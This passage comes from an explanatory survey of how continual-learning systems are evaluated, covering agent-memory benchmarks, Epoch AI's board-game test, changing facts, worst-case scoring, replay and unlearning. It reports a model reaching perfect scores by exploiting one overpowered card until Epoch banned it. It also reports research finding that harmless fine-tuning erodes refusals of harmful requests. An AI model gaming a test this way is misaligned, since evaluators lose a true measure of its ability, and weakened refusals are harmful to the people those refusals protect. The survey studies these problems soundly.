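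*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests an agent both during and after a series of program repairs. The agent works through 12 rounds covering nine kinds of repair, three of which appear twice. The repeated rounds show whether skills learned earlier still help when the same kind of repair returns. After the last round, the agent takes a separate test with two tasks for each of the nine kinds. This test weights every kind equally, so its score doesn't depend on which kinds were repeated, as the score on the repeated rounds does.

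There is less evidence on whether to store experience as text or in the weights. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of abstract puzzles, notes that researchers had not yet compared the two on tasks that recur.

### Learning a board game by playing it

The research group Epoch AI tests learning with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it requires little spatial reasoning. A person takes two to four hours to play the opening section once, and there are 21 objectives to complete. The models receive the rules and can take notes between attempts.

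Epoch AI published the first results in July, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Three leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played up to 30 times in a row without improving, and scored far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. A benchmark that reported only the final score would have shown this progress, but not whether it came from practice.

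The models explored too little, which was part of the problem. Players build a deck of 24 cards before each attempt, and the best deck can score about twice as much as the worst. But the models kept returning to a few types. They also made the same tactical mistakes throughout, such as pursuing objectives before dealing with nearby threats.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how Epoch AI later changed the test. A model now plays ten times, knowing that only the last two attempts count, and its score is the better of those two. To measure learning, Epoch subtracts the same model's score in a run of only two attempts, where it has to do well immediately. This *learning score* is similar to the gain in Continual Learning Bench, but the comparison run includes a little experience because the second attempt can benefit from the first.

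In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch attributes the change since July to better notes.

GPT-6 Astra greatly improved the scores in Epoch AI's game, reaching a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou. The best of 13 human players in a separate study had used the same card. Epoch has since banned it because it let players skip much of the planning that Epoch wanted to test. With the card banned, the best models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the top human.

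An outside auditor, Generality Labs, argued in July that the test might underestimate what models can learn. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes, and it suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability being tested. The scores therefore measure how well a model learns with minimal help, and a better harness might raise them.

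### When the right answer changes

Re-testing on old tasks can penalise a learner for being up to date. If Ben replaces Ana in an office on day 101 but the answer key still lists "Ana", a learner that answers "Ben" is marked wrong, while one that ignored the news is marked right.

The same problem can affect a harness that uses old cases to approve its updates. If a saved case expects the answer "Ana" and the harness allows no regressions, it will reject the update that teaches the agent about Ben. Someone has to correct or remove such cases when the facts change.

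In 2021, Joel Jang and colleagues proposed a remedy for language models that sorts the test facts into unchanged, updated and new ones. In an invented example, two learners are tested on 70 unchanged facts, 20 updated ones and 10 new ones. One learner has kept up with the changes but made some errors, while the other learned everything in the first period and nothing since.

| Test | Learner that updates | Learner that stopped |
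|---|---|---|
| 90 old questions, old answers | 70% | 100% |
| 90 old questions, current answers | 90% | 78% |
| Unchanged facts only | 90% | 100% |
| Updated facts only | 90% | 0% |
| New facts only | 90% | 0% |

With the old answers, the learner that stopped looks perfect and the other seems to have forgotten 30% of what it knew. The second learner has actually forgotten 10% of the unchanged facts, and the rest of its drop is not forgetting. Correcting the answers ranks the two learners correctly, but only the separate scores show that loss.

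The date a question asks about also matters. When Ben replaces Ana, the answer to "Who holds the office?" changes to Ben, but the answer to "Who held the office on day 50?" is still Ana. A learner that replaced Ana with Ben everywhere would pass a test on updated facts but get the question about day 50 wrong.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) introduces MEMPROBE, a test for agents with a written memory. The agent must decide whether new evidence should replace an old memory, leave it alone or be stored alongside it. For example, if a user moves from Paris to Rome, the agent should replace the city. If the user mentions that a friend lives in Rome, the agent should leave the user's city unchanged. If the user opens a second office in Rome, the agent should remember both offices. In the main version, the agent has to make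 this choice when the information arrives, before it knows the question. A comparison system receives exactly the relevant past conversations, which helps show whether an error came from failing to find the information or from misreading it.

### Losses that gain leaves out

Gain is an average over the items in the run, so it can be positive even if the system loses an ability that none of those items requires. If an agent's notes about one database made it worse at writing letters, its gain on database questions would not change.

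An average score can hide a decline even in an ability within the stream. In another experiment by Kang and colleagues, a frozen model worked through four tasks with images. The table compares the model's scores without any updates to those of the harness that allowed no losses.

| Task, in order | Without updates | After all updates |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 37.5 | 65.3 |
| Writing captions | 21.1 | 39.4 |
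| Locating a described object | 43.0 | 91.6 |
| Answering questions about images | 85.5 | 79.3 |
| Average | 46.8 | 68.9 |

The average score rose by 22 points, but the question answering score fell by six. The forgetting score for this run was only 0.2 because it covers only the earlier tasks, and question answering came last. Only a task-by-task comparison with the original model shows the loss. All four adaptive systems in the experiment did worse than the original model on question answering.

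Re-testing a model on every task in the stream also doesn't measure whether it has kept the abilities it had before the stream began. With every method that Zhang and colleagues tested, models trained on 100 sets of facts lost substantial accuracy on general mathematics and knowledge questions, which were not part of the training. Methods that kept more of the new facts didn't necessarily protect these older abilities. O-LoRA, which gives each set its own add-on matrices, retained about as many of the new facts as merged LoRA but preserved much more general ability after training on the fictional facts and the real questions.

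Stored text can cause such losses too. When Shu and colleagues tested agents on tasks outside the stream, the memories often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. To find these losses, evaluators need to test abilities that the stream doesn't cover, both with and without the accumulated memory.

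## When is re-testing on everything the right test?

Re-testing on every past task makes most sense when nobody can predict which tasks will return, or when a learner must keep an ability even if people rarely use it. Average reward weights each task by its share of future questions, but nobody knows those shares in the first case, and they don't determine how much the ability matters in the second.

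### When the future is unknown

A tester with no forecast of which tasks future questions will come from can judge each learner by its worst case, where every question comes from its weakest task. Learner A from the earlier example, with final accuracies of 82%, 78% and 72%, would then score 72%, while learner B, with 35%, 55% and 95%, would score only 35%. Choosing A also carries less possible regret. It loses at most 23 points compared with choosing B, if every question comes from task 3, while choosing B could lose 47 points, if every question comes from task 1.

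Weighting tasks equally is another response to ignorance, but it can rank learners differently from the worst case. A learner with accuracies of 100, 100 and 35 averages 78.3, which is higher than A's 77.3, but its guarantee is as poor as B's. The average also depends on how the experimenter divides the stream. If the slipping camera's upright month is split into two tasks of two weeks each, upright digits make up two-fifths of the average instead of a quarter, while the lowest accuracy stays the same.

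Neither rule covers tasks the learner has never seen. So not knowing the future is a reason to re-test on old tasks only if the future will resemble some part of the past.

Because of the stability gap, the worst moment may also fall between two tests. De Lange and colleagues define a *worst-case accuracy* for this:

$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{k}\,R(k,k) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\,m_k$$

Here $k$ is the number of tasks so far, and $m_k$ is the average minimum accuracy on the old tasks. On Split-MiniImagenet, worst-case accuracy was 4.1%, compared with an ordinary average of 32.9%. Different tasks can reach their lowest points at different times, so the learner may never have done that badly on all of them at once. The measure suits someone who needs a guarantee on each task at every moment.

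### Past data as a forecast

Complete ignorance about what will recur is rare, because streams usually contain evidence about it. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, examined the *New York Times*, parents' speech and email. In all three, the frequency, recency and pattern of an item's past appearances predicted whether it would be needed again. They argue that adaptation to these regularities explains the form of human memory.

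Some streams also repeat on a schedule. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) gives the examples of a pedestrian detector that trains through morning, noon, evening and night, and online shops whose data change with weekends, paydays and holidays. A tester could use records of these cycles to weight the old tasks. But most benchmark streams present each task only once, as *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) points out, so the tester has to choose the weights without such data.

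Even when old patterns return, remembering them may help little. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with frozen weights that makes predictions on tables of data. The model relies on up to 1,000 labelled rows supplied as context, so it forgets a pattern once that pattern's rows leave the context. The paper's system, MICE, stores old contexts and brings them back when they start to predict well again.

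Relearning a pattern took 50 rows in the easiest cases and more than 1,000 in the hardest. Removing the stored contexts lowered accuracy by an average of 5.6 points on 24 artificial streams with returning patterns, but by only 0.35 points on 29 real streams. MICE's largest gain over a window of the latest 1,000 rows was 4.7 points, on a real stream with a daily cycle. A window of 3,000 rows beat MICE on 21 of the real streams and ran about 2.5 times as fast. MICE was still slightly ahead on average because of a few streams with sharp changes.

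These results weaken the case for remembering everything, but only on streams like these, where correct labels arrive promptly and all errors count equally.

A forecast can also be wrong. Suppose a tester expects 80% of questions to come from the newest task, which favours B by 85.0 to 73.6. If there is a chance $u$ that the forecast is worthless, and the tester then assumes the worst case, the scores become

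$$\text{A: } 73.6(1-u) + 72u \qquad \text{B: } 85(1-u) + 35u$$

A is the better choice when $u$ exceeds about 0.24, so the tester needs a fairly reliable forecast before ignoring B's weakness on old tasks.

### Rare cases and promises to users

Some abilities matter more than their frequency suggests. Suppose a household robot has to stop for a child on the stairs once in every 100,000 steps, and forgetting how to stop would let it do its ordinary work slightly better, earning 0.001 more reward per step. If each failure to stop loses $c$ reward, forgetting loses an average of $c/100{,}000$ per step, so remembering gives a higher average reward only if $c$ is greater than 100. If a failure to stop loses only 1, the same as any other mistake, the robot earns more on average by forgetting.

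The test run also has to be long enough to include the rare case. The chance that a run of $n$ steps never includes it is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\Big)^n$$

which is 90% for 10,000 steps, 37% for 100,000 and still 5% for 300,000. A re-test can present the case 200 times in an afternoon.

Average reward can represent the child's safety in principle, but only if someone chooses a large enough $c$ and makes the run long enough. With a pass-mark re-test, someone must instead decide how many failures are acceptable.

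*Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar need in robot vacuum cleaners. Homes differ so much that the robots must adapt to each one, but they must also keep their original ability to recognise objects, avoid collisions and plan. A robot is unlikely to learn these abilities from one home's data alone.

A promise can create the same kind of obligation. If a company has told customers that its model will keep reading an old file format, the model should do so even if only a few customers use that format.

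An average can hide the loss of a single ability, so each required ability needs its own score and its own limit. The tester must apply these limits before the new version reaches users. Gao and colleagues' account of how robots learn from experience also includes validating new weights before release.

### Safety training after fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and companies then often fine-tune the models, training them further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken safety training even when the new data were harmless, as *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts. Refusing harmful requests is an old task in this case, so a test on the new data alone would not show the loss.

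Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss of refusal behavior in 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main experiment, on seven of the models, this happened in 54 of 63 versions trained on general instructions but in only 3 of 42 trained on school mathematics or medical questions.

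Models trained on mathematics still need the test, despite those figures. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after training on the same mathematics problems. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which had kept its refusals after mathematics training in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also found that when they repeated the same training with different random seeds, the compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

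Testing general ability doesn't reliably reveal the loss either. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data lowered one audio model's accuracy on a reasoning test by 5.3 points but raised its rate of unsafe answers by 53 points.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make models less safe, though. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with one to eight billion weights on five harmless datasets. They made five passes over each dataset and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions after every pass. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, and one smaller model was safer.

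Some of the measured harm was also a scoring error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a safety question with a single letter, which the automatic judge often marked as unsafe. A second judge, which measured refusals instead of harm, led to different conclusions about the same models.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made some models safer and others less safe. The paper recommends making safety tests mandatory when developing medical models. The mixed results support re-testing, because a developer can't tell in advance whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe. They also show that someone should read a sample of the answers as well as the automatic score.

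### General skills during further training

Companies also adapt language models by continuing their original training on specialised text, which can weaken general skills. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models adapted to legal or German text and how well they kept their general skills. They measured adaptation by the loss on held-out text from the new domain, where lower is better. For retention, they tested knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability, then averaged the drops in accuracy across the four groups, counting any improvement as zero.

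Instead of replaying a fixed share of old text, their method decides at each step how much to use:

1. The program draws twice as many passages as it can train on, about half of them old and half new.
2. It scores each new passage by the model's current loss minus the loss of a specialist model trained only on the new subject. A high score means there is still a lot to learn.
3. It scores each old passage by the current loss minus the original model's loss. A high score means the model has forgotten a lot.
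4. It trains on the half with the highest scores, whichever group they come from.

For example, a legal passage with a current loss of 1.4 and a specialist loss of 1.0 scores 0.4. An old passage whose loss has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.2, so the legal passage has priority. At the start, the model has forgotten nothing, so every old passage scores zero. Towards the end, old text made up 19% to 32% of the training data.

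The table shows results for Nemotron (12 billion weights) on legal text and Qwen3.5 (nine billion) on German. The last row shows a simple alternative that averages the weights of the original and specialist models, with the original counting for 80%.

| Method | Legal loss, Nemotron | General skills lost (points) | German loss, Qwen | General skills lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.972 | 12.2 | 1.793 | 10.8 |
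| Low fixed replay (10% legal, 17% German) | 0.967 | 6.7 | 1.796 | 5.2 |
| Medium fixed replay (20%, 32%) | 0.970 | 5.5 | 1.807 | 3.9 |
| High fixed replay (50%, 65%) | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.867 | 2.9 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.967 | 4.9 | 1.790 | 6.1 |
| Averaged weights | 1.225 | 0.0 | 2.044 | 0.1 |

If we tested only retention, we would choose the averaged weights, which kept almost every skill but learned much less about the new subject. Training without replay scored almost as well as Replay on Demand on the new subject, so testing only that subject would not show that it lost about twice as much general skill.

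On Nemotron, Replay on Demand matched or beat low and medium fixed replay on both scores. On Qwen, low fixed replay preserved more skill than Replay on Demand and learned German almost as well. Thede and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the old text they used, which came from Nemotron's training data because Qwen's isn't public and may represent Qwen's skills less well. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Replay on Demand also needs extra computation to score passages and train the specialist, and it can't detect the loss of a skill that the stored text doesn't cover.

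Their analysis also shows how far ordinary practice is from weighting all past data equally. Training with a fixed share $r$ of old text amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{new}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{old}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

where each $L$ is the average loss per token. With 10% replay, $\kappa$ is 0.11, and with 50% it is 1. Nemotron first trained on about 20 trillion tokens, and the new subject had about five billion. Giving every token equal weight would therefore make $\kappa$ about 4,000, which corresponds to a replay share of 99.98%. Anyone who adapts a model in the usual way has chosen to favour the new subject. The retention score tells them what that choice costs.

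### What applications need

Verwimp and colleagues describe five practical problems that require continual learning: correcting a model's errors, specialising it, training it on small devices, updating it with less computation than retraining would take, and reinforcement learning. Most of the authors work at universities, so the list largely reflects researchers' views of applications rather than a survey of companies.

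Retention matters in several of these problems, but more for some old knowledge than for the rest. When developers correct an outdated fact, they want the model's other answers to stay the same. When they specialise a model, it should keep whatever general ability its users still need.

One example is a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 and then updated with articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity fell by 10% on the two new years and rose by 5% on earlier years. If every year counts equally, the update made the model worse. By a rough calculation, the update was worthwhile for anyone who expected more than a third of future text to resemble the 2018 and 2019 articles.

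Equal weights can also exaggerate the value of new learning. One speech recogniser learned rare medical terms and the names of users' relatives but became slightly worse at ordinary words. The special terms made up less than 1% of the text. If accuracy on them rises by 30 points, overall accuracy rises by at most 0.3 points, so a loss of 0.4 points on all other words would outweigh the gain. Yet an equally weighted average of one test on special terms and one on ordinary words would rise by almost 15 points.

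Research benchmarks also tend to limit the wrong resource. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers from four conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the amount of stored data, while more than half didn't mention the cost of computation. Yet storing the ImageNet photographs costs about 66 cents a month, while training a model on them once costs about $500. Where storage is cheap and the law allows keeping old data, a fairer re-test would let learners store it and limit their computation instead.

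### Data that the learner must delete

A high retention score is a fault when the learner should have forgotten something. European privacy law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a company may have to remove what a model learned from those data. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, give the example of a service robot that helps someone through medical treatment. Afterwards, the person may not want visitors to find any trace of the treatment. In their set-up, the user tells the learner to remember a task permanently, learn it temporarily or forget it.

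Ordinary forgetting doesn't meet this duty. It may happen too slowly, and a low score can hide knowledge that a little retraining would bring back. Liu and colleagues therefore require *exact unlearning*. If $D$ is all the data and $D_f$ the part to delete, the model after deletion must have the same probability distribution as a model trained only on the rest:

$$R_A\big(D,\,A(D),\,D_f\big) \overset{d}{=} A\big(D \setminus D_f\big)$$

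Here $A$ is the training procedure, $R_A$ is the deletion procedure, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two results have the same distribution.

After a task is deleted, the model should score about the same on it as a model that never trained on it, rather than as low as possible. Suppose the model scores 90% on the task before deletion, and a model that never trained on it would score 60% because related tasks help. The target is then about 60%. A score of 88% after deletion suggests that the deletion failed, while a score of 10% is also suspicious because it reveals that someone deliberately removed the task. Even a score of 60% doesn't prove that every trace of the task is gone.

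Deletion requests also keep arriving while the model is in use. *ICCU* (2026) adds that handling a new request must not restore anything deleted earlier or damage the model's other abilities. After every request, a tester then has to check that the deleted tasks stay deleted and that the retained ones still work. Average accuracy should exclude the deleted tasks, because otherwise a learner that failed to delete them would score higher than one that succeeded.
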